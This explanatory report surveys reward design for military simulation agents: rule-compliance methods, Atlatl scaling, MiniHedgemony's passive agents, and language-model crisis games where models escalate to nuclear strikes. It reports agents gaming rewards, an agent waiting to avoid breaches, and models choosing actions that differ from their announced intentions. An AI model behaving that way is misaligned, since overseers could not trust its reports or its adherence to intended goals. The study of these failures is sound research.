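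Stating the rule in words worked much better, at least for a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached both goals without a breach in 44 per cent of games when it had to infer the rule from other people's behaviour, and in 90.7 per cent when it was given the rule. The second figure is more relevant to armies because they write most of their doctrine down. Even when given the rule, the model failed in about one game in eleven, and nearly all of these failures were breaches, since it almost always completed the task.

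### Counting breaches separately, or ruling them out

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) has the agent learn two separate totals for each action, the expected task reward and the expected rule breaches. The strict version of the method considers only the actions with the fewest expected breaches and picks the one with the highest expected task reward, so a higher task reward can never justify more expected breaches. The size of the penalty no longer matters, because doubling it doubles every policy's breach total and leaves their order unchanged. A looser version multiplies the breach total by a weight and adds it to the task total. The designer must then make the weight large enough, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

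The method also uses formal logic to decide what counts as a breach. Neufeld tests it on the arcade game Pac-Man, with a duty to be benevolent. Under one rule, eating a person is not benevolent, and under another, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. A theorem prover works out from these rules which moves are forbidden. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, similarly combine general bans, definitions and exceptions. A designer who has to attach a penalty to each situation by hand can easily miss some.

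Neufeld trained agents in a small maze with one ghost and tested them over 1,000 games. Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating the ghost.

| How the rule was applied | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Separate count during training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Forbidden moves blocked during play | 46.6% | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The separate count removed five-sixths of the breaches. Blocking removed all of them, but the agent lost many games. It had trained without the block, so its plans still depended on a move it could no longer make. Neufeld compares it to a car that finds out it may not enter a private road only when it gets there, and has to turn back. An agent that trains with the block in place, as ReLeGSim's does with its masks, should lose far fewer games, though Neufeld did not test this. Combining the two methods worked best because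 the agent learned to plan around the rule and the block caught most of the remaining errors.

A larger maze with two ghosts exposed problems with both methods. The agent with blocked moves still sometimes ate a ghost, probably because it was trapped between the two and had no permitted move left. The agent using the strict version of the separate count stayed at its starting point, where it could not break any rule. A battalion with the same priorities might never leave its assembly area, since nearly every useful action in war risks breaking a rule.

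Neufeld also identifies rules that the method handles badly, including those that apply only when the agent is already breaking another rule. For example, a company might be required to stay out of a village but, if it enters, to do so on foot. Entering on foot and entering with tanks would incur the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to choose the lesser breach.

The last method is a hard limit in the simulator, which Möbius and colleagues mention for fixed boundaries such as no-go areas. Unlike blocking an action, which takes an option away from one agent, a hard limit changes the simulated world so that no sequence of orders can bring a unit into the area. This is the most secure of the four methods, but it is unrealistic, because real troops can enter a no-go area by mistake or under pressure. If the limit also stops the enemy from entering or firing into the area, an agent trained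 by self-play may learn to shelter its units there. The record will also contain no breaches, so an analyst cannot tell whether a plan would put a real commander under strong pressure to break the rule. A separate count of breaches keeps that information, so it is the better choice when the purpose is to examine the plan and not just to control the agent.

### Harm that the simulation leaves out

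None of these methods works directly on harm that the simulation does not represent. ReLeGSim's agent receives information about the terrain, the forces on both sides, the available fire support, its objective and its earlier orders, but not about civilians. Atlatl has cities, which earn points for the side that holds them, but it does not model their inhabitants. Neither simulation therefore provides the data needed to calculate a penalty for civilian deaths or to let a theorem prover reason about them.

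Instead of modeling civilians, a designer could forbid all fire on built-up areas, but this would block some lawful attacks and would not protect refugees on a road. Adding civilians to the simulation is better, but someone then has to decide where they are, when they flee, how often each weapon harms them and how much of this the agent can see. Each choice needs its own evidence. Until someone has done this work, a finding that an agent's plan killed no civilians reflects how the software was built and is not evidence that the plan would spare them.

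### Why learning weakens as the battle grows

The early Atlatl experiment by Black and Darken used a single starting position. Black's doctoral dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), tested agents on new random positions in every game. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 hexes, with more units on the larger ones. For each size, Black trained one agent that saw the whole board and one with a local view, which keeps the area around the moving unit in full detail and compresses the rest into a ring around it. Both agents trained for 10 million steps and then played 100,000 games against a scripted opponent.

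The script's units attack any enemy within reach. If none is within reach, they advance on enemies and cities when their side is at least as strong as the other, and head for the nearest city when their side is weaker. The score counts damage done and cities held, minus the same for the enemy.

| Board | Learner, local view | Learner, whole board | Script | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
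| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 | −724 |
| 8 × 8 | −395 | −886 | 131 | −948 |
| 10 × 10 | −620 | −1,116 | 135 | −1,158 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 | −1,365 |

Scores on different boards are not directly comparable, because larger forces can lose more, but the ranking within each row is clear. The better learner scores higher than the script on boards up to 5 by 5 and lower on larger boards. On the largest board, the learner that sees everything scores hardly better than one that moves at random.

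The main reason is that the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the size of the board and the number of units, while the amount of training stayed the same. The agent also plays fewer games on larger boards. On the smallest board, a side with three units makes at most 18 decisions per game, so 10 million steps cover at least 550,000 games. On the largest, a side with twelve units can make up to 288 decisions per game, so the same number of steps may cover only about 35,000 games.

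The discount factor, 0.93 per decision, probably made matters worse, because the agent moves one unit at a time. With three units, a reward four turns away is 12 decisions away and counts for 42 per cent of its value. With twelve units, it is 48 decisions away and counts for 3 per cent. The agent could therefore plan less far ahead with a larger force, although larger boards need longer plans. Black had tuned the discount factor in similar scenarios but not for this experiment.

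The local view helped even on the smallest board, which Black had not expected. The proposed explanation is that the moving unit is always at the centre of the view, so what the agent learns in one corner of the board also applies in another.

### Dividing the task between levels

Black and Darken proposed handling large battles through a chain of command, as armies do. A "commander" receives a coarse map of the whole board and sets goals for "managers". Each manager receives a somewhat more detailed view and sets goals for "operators", which control single units and receive information about their own surroundings. Each level then has a smaller problem to learn, and the designers can train one level at a time.

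Black first tried a simpler, two-level version on 10-by-10 hex boards. A learning manager sent three units at a time to one of 49 areas, and the script handled their movement and combat. The manager chose again only when all its surviving units had arrived, so it made far fewer decisions than an agent that moves every unit.

Over five sets of starting positions, this hybrid averaged 490 points against the script, while an agent that learned to move every unit itself averaged −603. The script averaged 45 against itself (the dissertation prints −0.9, but the five results in the same table average 45). The hybrid beat the script on all five sets, by between 131 and 735 points.

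These gains are large, but they were measured on only 50 starting positions, repeated across 500,000 test games. Each set contained ten positions, and Black tested each manager on the same ten it had trained on, so a manager could have memorised good openings for them. Black writes that the method did not yet generalise to new positions. The comparison with the unit-level learner is also somewhat unfair, because that agent used the whole-board view, which had performed badly in the earlier experiment.

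Another of Black's methods did work on new random positions, though only on 5 by 5 boards. Before every move, it predicts the final score that each of several scripts and trained agents would achieve, and lets the one with the highest prediction choose the move. With eight models to choose from, it averaged 131 points, about 63 per cent more than the best single model, a script that averaged 80. All the predictions assumed an enemy that follows one particular script, and nobody knows how well they would work against a different one.

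The full three-level chain of command brought no improvement. The best combination used scripts at every level, and combinations with a learned level did much worse. Black suggests that a poor decision by the commander puts the manager in a situation it did not encounter in training, so errors build up down the chain. The parts had also been tuned only separately.

### Wrong goals and weak play

The battalion that chases retreating companies gets bad results because it pursues the wrong goal, though it may pursue it very well. The Atlatl agent that loses to a script may have the right goal but play badly. An analyst who sees only the outcome of the battle can easily mistake one problem for the other.

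An agent with the wrong goal shows what a force can do when it pursues a goal other than its commander's. A simulated battalion rewarded only for kills would inflict heavy enemy losses but fail to take the bridge it was sent to capture, and an analyst might conclude that the bridge is too hard to take. An agent that ignores civilians would make an attack look faster and easier than a lawful one could be.

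A weak agent makes its own side look worse than it is. On Atlatl's 10 by 10 boards, the learner with the local view lost by 620 points on average, while the script won by 135 with the same kinds of force. An analyst who saw only the learner's results might recommend more units when the problem was the agent's poor play. If the weak agent plays the enemy, it makes a risky plan look safe.

An agent that plays badly can look well behaved if a report counts only rule breaches. The NormGym agent that stood waiting broke few rules, but it had failed to learn the task. Its reward function favoured moving, since a 60-step detour that followed the rules would have scored 14 points and waiting scored −10.

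To tell whether an agent's poor play comes from its training or its reward function, a team could have a person or a good script play the same games and calculate the reward they would have earned. If they earn more than the agent, the agent is playing badly even by the reward it was trained on. If the agent earns more and experts still reject what it did, the reward function is at fault. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored higher than human players, so more training would not have fixed its behavior.

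The two faults can also occur together, and Atlatl's own reward function allows this. It rewards the agent for each gain in score, multiplied by the share of its original strength that remains, and adds 25 points at the end of the game. A fall in the score counts as zero. Suppose a side with 300 points of strength inflicts 10 points of damage and suffers 40. The score falls by 30, but the immediate reward is zero, the same as for doing nothing. The loss only reduces later rewards by 13 per cent, so an agent that expects 90 more points loses 12 of them. It therefore has a reason to accept some exchanges that lower the score. Black reports that the final 25 points discourage reckless moves on the last turn, but under the formula printed in the dissertation, the agent receives them however the game ends and whatever its losses. This mismatch between reward and score is probably not the main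 cause of the defeats on large boards, since an agent with the same reward function beat the script on small ones.

Such errors cancel out in a comparison of plans only if the agent plays every plan equally badly. In ReLeGSim, the attacker has to coordinate companies and fire support in space and time to win, while the defender has to hold an area. An agent that is poor at coordination would make attacks look harder than they are, and a study that used it on both sides would tend to favour defence.

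## A strategic wargame played under different rewards

ReLeGSim and Atlatl simulate single battles. Hedgemony, a tabletop game from the research organisation RAND, covers decisions that governments make years before a battle, such as which forces to build and where to station them. In 2026 two Stanford students trained agents on a small version of the game and varied the reward. Agents that learned from the game's own scoring kept improving, while agents with an added penalty for losses or for acting gradually became passive, which could easily be mistaken for deterrence.

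### From tabletop game to course project

Hedgemony's players represent the United States, its main partners and its competitors. Each has objectives, a set of forces and a pool of resources that refills periodically. Players outline a strategy, then divide their forces and money to match it. In RAND's *Hedgemony* (2020), the designer Michael Linick explains that the US player mostly wants to preserve the status quo and faces great uncertainty, so the best approach is to hedge, hence the "d" in the name. Chris Dougherty, who contributed to the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, says in the same publication that the game helped to develop that strategy.

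Much of the realism comes from the participants. Cole (2021), in an article also titled *Hedgemony*, describes two games at the Marine Corps War College with about 15 players each. Specialists on Russia, China and the Middle East advised the students who played America's rivals, so that their moves would suit the countries they represented. Cole thinks the exercise would have failed if the students had simply been as wily as they liked. North Korea won one round because its aims were modest and the other players hardly noticed or resisted them.

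Wang and Soatto's *MiniHedgemony* reduces the game to an attacker and a defender who choose their actions simultaneously for 20 turns. Each agent receives 23 numbers describing its own position, its resources, some public information and the progress of the game, but does not see the opponent's plans. With only two players, no third country can win unnoticed, and no specialist checks whether a move suits the country making it. The software blocks invalid moves, but the paper mentions no laws, treaties or other norms that a player could break.

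MiniHedgemony is a student project for CS 224R, Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning. The paper almost certainly dates from June 2026, although the year in its footer is 2025, probably left over from the previous year's template. Stanford's list *cs224r final projects* names Tian Gao as the students' mentor. Gao is listed as a teaching assistant on Stanford's 2026 course page, *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but not on the 2025 page of the same name. The 2026 page sets a deadline of 8 June for project reports.

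### The training and the test for each reward

Wang and Soatto varied the reward while keeping the rules, available actions and starting position as similar as possible. One version used the game's own scoring, a loss-averse version penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and an action-cost version discouraged unnecessary or expensive actions. The paper gives neither the scoring formula nor the size of the penalties, so readers cannot work out how strongly each version favoured caution.

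Each side first trained against a rule-based opponent for 150 million steps, or 7.5 million full games if a step is one turn. Two agents that start from random play can reinforce each other's bad habits, which this warm-up was meant to prevent. The agents then entered a league similar to the one that trained AlphaStar, but much smaller. They trained against stored copies of earlier agents, as in the Coliseum that APL built for AlphaDogfight, and the attacking and defending agents took turns learning. Training against old opponents as well as new ones makes an agent less likely to learn only how to beat the latest one.

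Even so, training was fragile. Agents without memory were unstable, so the students switched to networks that carry information from one turn to the next. One version of the training improved, collapsed and then partly recovered. It became stable only when the students added a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the policy.

Before comparing behaviour under different rewards, Wang and Soatto required each reward to pass a test they call a monotonicity gate. To pass, later generations of agents had to beat earlier ones reliably. They used the gate to avoid reading a strategy into the moves of agents that had never learned to play.

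### Attack and defence under the game's own scoring

Every stored attacker played every stored defender, and the students converted the results into Elo ratings. When the game's own scoring was the reward, later agents consistently beat earlier ones over roughly 50 generations.

| | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the start of the run | below 300 | near 1,000 |
| Rating at the end | nearly 1,600 | nearly 2,000 |
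| Gain per 100 million training steps | 139.7 | 76.9 |
| Typical distance from the fitted trend | 42 | 131 |

Attack improved about 1.8 times as fast as defence, and more steadily. Wang and Soatto suggest that an attacker can improve by refining a few ways of applying pressure, whereas a defender has to prepare for many. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Attack also started at a much lower level, so there may have been more basic mistakes to correct.

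Learning faster is not the same as being stronger. At the end of the run, defence still rated about 400 points higher, which predicts roughly ten wins in eleven. But this lead depends on the training too, because the students gave defence a budget of 20 million steps for every 10 million that attack received. Their fitted trends, with *C* as the millions of steps each side has trained, are

attack rating = 433 + 1.397 × C

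defence rating = 860 + 0.769 × C

The lines cross at about 680 million steps. Attack's final rating corresponds to about 830 million steps, at which point the defence line reaches only about 1,500. Attack might therefore have finished ahead if both sides had trained with equal budgets. This is a rough estimate, since a different budget would have changed the opponents each side met. The paper also says the fits start at generation 140, which seems inconsistent with a run of roughly 50 generations.

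### Passive play under the added penalties

With loss aversion or action costs added to the reward, the agents often became passive, and many games timed out. Sometimes both sides learned to protect their scores by avoiding engagements that could lower them. Neither version reliably passed the gate. The study therefore compares one reward under which training worked with two under which it failed. It cannot show how stable cautious and bold strategies differ, or how a competent loss-averse player would behave. Wang and Soatto acknowledge this and call the training failure their central finding.

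They explain the failure as double counting, because Hedgemony's rules already reward caution. Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 points. If it fails, the attacker loses 5 points' worth of forces immediately and, on average, another 5 later, when the rival exploits the gap. The attack is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

An agent that learns from the total score has already taken the later losses into account. If the designer now doubles the penalty for failure to make the agent prudent, the same attack is worth

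0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

The agent will stop attacking, even though the game's own scoring favours the attack.

Double counting could explain the passive play, but so could penalties that were too large, or more of the instability that had already caused one collapse. Failing the gate does not show which explanation is correct. If waiting is the best strategy under some reward, later agents cannot beat earlier ones, and the reward fails the gate even when training has worked perfectly. The paper describes the failure both as unstable training and as convergence on passive play, which would mean different things for anyone studying restraint.

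### How a cost for acting makes waiting stable

A one-move game shows how a penalty for acting can lead both sides to wait. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to act, by moving forces into a disputed region, or to wait. If only one acts, it gains 2 points and the other loses 4. Otherwise, neither score changes. The designer then adds a 3-point penalty for acting.

| Choices | Game's own score (A, B) | Score with the cost (A, B) |
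|---|---|---|
| Both act | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
| A acts, B waits | 2, −4 | −1, −4 |
| A waits, B acts | −4, 2 | −4, −1 |
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the game's own score, acting is always better. It gains 2 points against a rival that waits and avoids a loss of 4 against one that acts, so mutual action is the only Nash equilibrium. With a penalty of 3 for acting, mutual waiting also becomes an equilibrium, because a side that acts while its rival waits scores −1 instead of 0. Mutual action remains an equilibrium, because a side that stops while its rival continues drops from −3 to −4. A penalty below 2 would leave only mutual action, and a penalty above 4 only mutual waiting.

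When both outcomes are stable, the agents' starting habits can decide between them. If *q* is the probability that the rival acts, acting is the better choice when

2 × (1 − q) − 3 > −4 × q

which means when *q* is above one half. Agents that warm up against a script that acts 40 per cent of the time will learn to wait, and once they meet each other, neither has a reason to change. After a script that acts 60 per cent of the time, they will learn to act and go on acting. The rule-based opponent in MiniHedgemony's warm-up could have had a similar influence.

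The average game score is 0 for both sides either way, so it would not show the difference. Wang and Soatto therefore had good reason to record timeouts as well as wins.

### Why safe shaping can still change the outcome

The action cost is not a change in potential, because the agent never gets the points back. Without discounting, the designer could make it one by subtracting 3 points when a force deploys and adding them back when the force returns or the game ends. Potential-based bonuses preserve Nash equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that any other kind of bonus may change the equilibria of some game. Wang and Soatto knew that their penalties had no such guarantee and expected them to shift the equilibrium.

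Even a potential-based bonus can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. This matters because two agents can have equilibria with very different results, whereas a single agent's optimal policies all earn the same return. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, show for a common family of learning algorithms that a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing an agent's initial estimates of how good each situation is. These estimates influence what the agent tries early in training, and therefore what the other agent experiences and learns.

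Suppose the cost of 3 in the example is part of the real game, perhaps the price of fuel, and that the game lasts several turns. Mutual action and mutual waiting are then both equilibria. A potential that gives deployed forces a high value would lead both agents to act more often at first, which could push *q* above one half and lead them to settle on acting. A potential that favours forces in reserve could lead them to wait. Neither bonus changes which equilibria exist, but each side is 3 points better off when both wait. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier experiments in which potential-based shaping made the better equilibrium more likely. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed shaping function may also lead agents to a less desirable one.

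This also means that passive play can be the right choice. If the 3-point penalty for acting reflects a real loss, two agents that wait have found the better outcome. But if the designer added the penalty only to encourage discipline, their restraint comes from the training.

### Why risk aversion is hard to write as a reward

An ordinary reward function can also fail to capture loss aversion, even with a single agent. A cautious commander cares about how bad the worst outcomes of a whole campaign could be, but the function adds up points for separate events, so it can fail to reflect how losses combine.

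Suppose a commander has two bases, A and B, and a choice of two plans. Under the first plan, the enemy captures both bases in 10 per cent of games and neither in the rest. Under the second, it captures only A in 10 per cent of games, only B in another 10 per cent, and neither in the rest. Each base falls equally often under either plan, so a fixed penalty for each lost base gives both plans the same expected total. But in the worst tenth of games, the commander loses two bases under the first plan and only one under the second. A commander who wants to avoid disaster would therefore prefer the second plan. Raising the penalty would not make the agent prefer it, though it might make the agent avoid useful actions that put any base at risk.

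A designer could penalise the second loss more heavily than the first. That works in this example, but in a longer game the designer would have to know in advance which combinations of losses make up the worst games, and those combinations change as the agent learns. Wang and Soatto cite *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) for the argument that writing risk aversion into the reward typically makes agents too cautious, and that in general no change to the reward produces the intended behaviour.

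The alternative is to change the learning algorithm so that it improves the worst outcomes directly, but this can fail too. In one of Greenberg and colleagues' experiments, an agent could reach its target by a risky short path or a safer long one. The risk-averse algorithm learned to avoid the short path. As training went on, up to half the games followed the long path, but the algorithm did not learn from these successes because it used only the worst games. The researchers call this "blindness to success". Phasing in the risk aversion fixed this problem but made the agent less cautious, so it no longer preferred the long path. The agent found and preferred the long path only when the researchers also changed how training games were sampled.

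### Deterrence, the advantage of attack and the missing runs

A penalty for acting may lead two MiniHedgemony agents to avoid each other for 20 turns, which an analyst might mistake for deterrence, where a side holds back because it expects a damaging response. In the one-move example, A waits even though B is doing nothing, and acting would lose points only because of the designer's 3-point penalty. To test whether an agent is deterred, the students could remove the opponent's ability to respond and train the agent a little further. The agent should start to attack if it had been deterred, but keep waiting if the penalty was holding it back.

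Attack's faster gains are measured per training step, so they don't show that attackers have the advantage or that extra spending on defence brings poor returns. Training a neural network for 100 million more steps is nothing like increasing a defence budget. In the fitted trends, which side looks stronger depends on how long each has trained. Checking for a real advantage would take several independent training runs with equal budgets, then further runs with different starting resources. If the same side kept winning after its ratings had stopped rising, the advantage would more likely come from the game's rules, though it could still disappear in the full Hedgemony or in a real rivalry.

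The most useful test of the passive agents would be to freeze one and train a new opponent against it under the same reward. If the new opponent earns more by acting, the original pair had not reached an equilibrium and their training had failed. If it finds nothing better than waiting, and the same holds with the sides reversed, passivity is probably a stable response to that reward. A second check would be more exploration during training. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward shaping for several agents, reports evidence that it makes agents less likely to settle too early on poor behaviour.

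The students could also raise each penalty gradually from zero, starting with agents that already play well under the game's own scoring. A sharp change at a particular value would suggest a threshold like those in the one-move example. They could test the double-counting explanation by changing the rules so that lost forces no longer weaken a side later in the game. If the explanation is right, the same loss-averse penalty should then harm the agents' play less.

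Wang and Soatto propose trying larger leagues, testing the agents against people and scripted opponents, and getting the failed versions through the gate before comparing strategies. They write that the agents do not yet play at human level. Games against people would show whether the agents' ratings rose over 50 generations because their strategy improved or mainly because they got better at playing against other members of the league.

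## Crisis games played by language models

The agents in MiniHedgemony learned to play from millions of practice games. A language model can play a similar crisis game with no practice, because it has general knowledge of diplomacy and war from its training text. In published experiments, language models often escalate the conflict, sometimes to nuclear war. Specialists disagree about whether the models or the games cause this.

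### Objectives given in words

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers then train it further, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. The model has therefore also learned from rewards, but not from rewards for winning a war. During a game, it usually learns nothing new. It receives a text prompt that describes its role, the situation and the required form of answer, and it writes a move.

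In crisis games played by language models, the prompt partly takes the place of a reward function. It might instruct the model to hold a disputed region, but no formula sets how much the region is worth compared with a destroyed city. The model has to make that comparison from its general training, and two models may make it differently. Unlike an agent trained only on a reward function, a language model may also give some weight to civilian lives that the prompt never mentions, but that weight is not recorded anywhere.

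Some designers add numerical weights. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game that the institute, a research centre at George Mason University, held in November 2025. NATO defence attachés played against an off-the-shelf AI system, which represented Russia using a weighted model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation. The weights resemble those set by hand in air-combat rewards, but the system was not trained to follow them.

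### Eight nations and 27 moves

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential experiment in which eight invented nations interacted for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model played all eight nations. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each nation had goals, some of which conflicted, and the researchers told the model in the prompt that actions would have real consequences. They tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 150 runs in all.

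The researchers scored every action, from −2 points for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Posturing scored 4, non-violent escalation 12 and violence 28. They added up each nation's points for the day and averaged the totals. They did not show the models these scores, so the models could not optimize for them. The table shows the neutral scenario.

| Model | Violent acts per run | Nuclear strikes per run | Average escalation score |
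|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

All the models escalated at the start, none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, and all tended to build up their armed forces. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day.

The average score is a poor guide to danger. GPT-4 took no violent actions, yet it scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which sometimes launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4 collected many points for posturing and non-violent pressure. Llama-2-Chat's 0.4 nuclear strikes per run added only about 0.2 points to its score, which is averaged over eight nations and 14 days.

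GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, and Rivera and colleagues present its results separately because developers do not release such models as products. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes. The contrast with GPT-4 suggests that later training restrains a model, but part of the difference may be noise, because a player choosing at random from the menu of 27 actions would pick each one about 4 per cent of the time. Some of the base model's stated reasons were also filler text or the opening lines of *Star Wars*.

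### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

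The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, one was a return to the starting line, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and 10 involved nuclear weapons. Each option had a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

After each turn, the side with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. This rule favoured escalation, and a second rule strengthened the effect. A threat to destroy cities had a value of 850 but counted as only 350 until one side had crossed the threshold of nuclear use. The gap between this threat and an all-out conventional effort, valued at 100, was therefore 250 before that point and 750 after it. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the rules for territory and victory included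 no penalty for civilian deaths.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) and strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. The one game without tactical nuclear use, GPT-5.2 against itself, ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a summary from Payne's university, King's College London, applies the 95 per cent figure to nuclear threats.

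Payne's category of tactical use can confuse readers because it covers every action worth 450 or more, including two options, at 850 and 950, that are threats rather than attacks. He notes that strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times. If those were three separate games in which no nuclear weapon was ever fired, 17 of the 21 games would have involved actual use. Accidents in the simulation also sometimes moved a nuclear-level action up by one to three steps, which could turn a threat into a strike.

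The 95 per cent is also a share of games, so crossing the line once is enough for a game to count, and a long game offers many chances to do so. Six of the 30 options are worth 450 or more. Two players choosing at random for an average game of about 16 turns would almost certainly pick one of the six at some point. Payne counts 28 such choices that were followed by another turn, and the final turns can add at most 42. The models therefore made such choices in between 4 and 11 per cent of roughly 650 decisions. That rate would still be alarming in a real government, but it is far lower than if the models had reached for nuclear weapons at every opportunity.

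Deadlines had a large effect. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The win counts below exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Games in which it chose 450 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

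GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, and its opponents took advantage. In games with a deadline, it crossed the 450 threshold every time. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that strong pressure can override. But the deadline games also had different scenarios. In one, players were told that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the regime's survival was at stake. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The mineral contest best isolates the deadline's effect because its prompt did not mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 played only two games of it against other models.

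No model chose a concession, which Payne calls puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation. A simpler explanation is the territory rule. A concession has a negative value, so it widens the gap and loses more territory than doing nothing, and the rules don't reward a side for ending the crisis by compromise.

### A crisis that stayed peaceful until the goal changed

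In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results from their own game but did not get them. The game placed two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a border. The players wrote moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and at first they set their own aims.

In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon in use.

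This striking result comes from very little data. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their essay does not name the model. If "a few" means three, the absence of nuclear use is compatible with a true rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If Red kept its new weapons in the third version, the goal may have mattered only in combination with them. League and Dawson say they cannot determine the cause from their runs, because their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the form of the moves.

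### Three explanations for escalation

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) trace escalation to the models' training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and far less writing deals with ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also overstate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would then learn a distorted account of how leaders decide. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

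A test that changed only the language gives this view some support. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked nine models to make the last move of a crisis in which only their side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The goal and the options were the same in both languages, so they cannot explain the difference. Different training texts could explain it, but so could weaker reasoning in one of the languages.

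The training text cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it was the same in all of Payne's games, and GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the open-ended ones than in those with deadlines. Panda and Reddie also write that Payne blames RLHF for making models escalate, but he hypothesizes that it made GPT-5.2 more restrained.

League and Dawson suspect that the objective given to the models drives escalation. GPT-5.2's reasoning in one of Payne's deadline games is consistent with this, since it escalated after noting that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)". One of the seven prompt changes that Rivera's team tested on three models removed the nations' goals. Severe actions by GPT-3.5 then fell significantly. Those by GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not, but these two models had committed almost no violence to begin with. The GPT-3.5 result is only weak evidence that goals drive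 escalation, because about one of the 21 comparisons would look significant by chance.

Jensen and colleagues provide much more data on how wording affects single decisions. Using a benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, they tested eight models on many variants of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8 to 23 per cent of the time. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate for three of the eight models.

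The third possible explanation is the menu of actions. A list that includes nuclear attack presents the player with an option it might not have thought of, and may leave out a compromise it would have proposed. The evidence so far is weak. Jensen and colleagues offered five options in a crisis, two of them nuclear, so random choice would have produced a nuclear response 40 per cent of the time. All eight models stayed well below that rate, which shows that they were not choosing at random, but the result does not show what they would have written without a list.

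These explanations can all be partly right. Training may give the model a range of possible behaviour, with the objective and the menu determining which behaviour appears. The remedies differ, though. A designer can fix a problem with the objective by rewriting a sentence, but if the cause is the training text, every game played with that model will have the same bias, however carefully the designer words the prompt.

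### An experiment that could separate them

League and Dawson propose an experiment that keeps the scenario and model version fixed while varying both the goals and the form of the moves. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With two additions, the experiment could also test the role of the training text.

The first addition is a peaceful goal. Red would either set its own aims, have orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, or have orders to settle it without war. Comparing these versions would separate the effect of having any assigned goal from the effect of a coercive one. Each version would run 100 times with a menu of moves and 100 times with free-form moves, for a total of 600 runs across six conditions.

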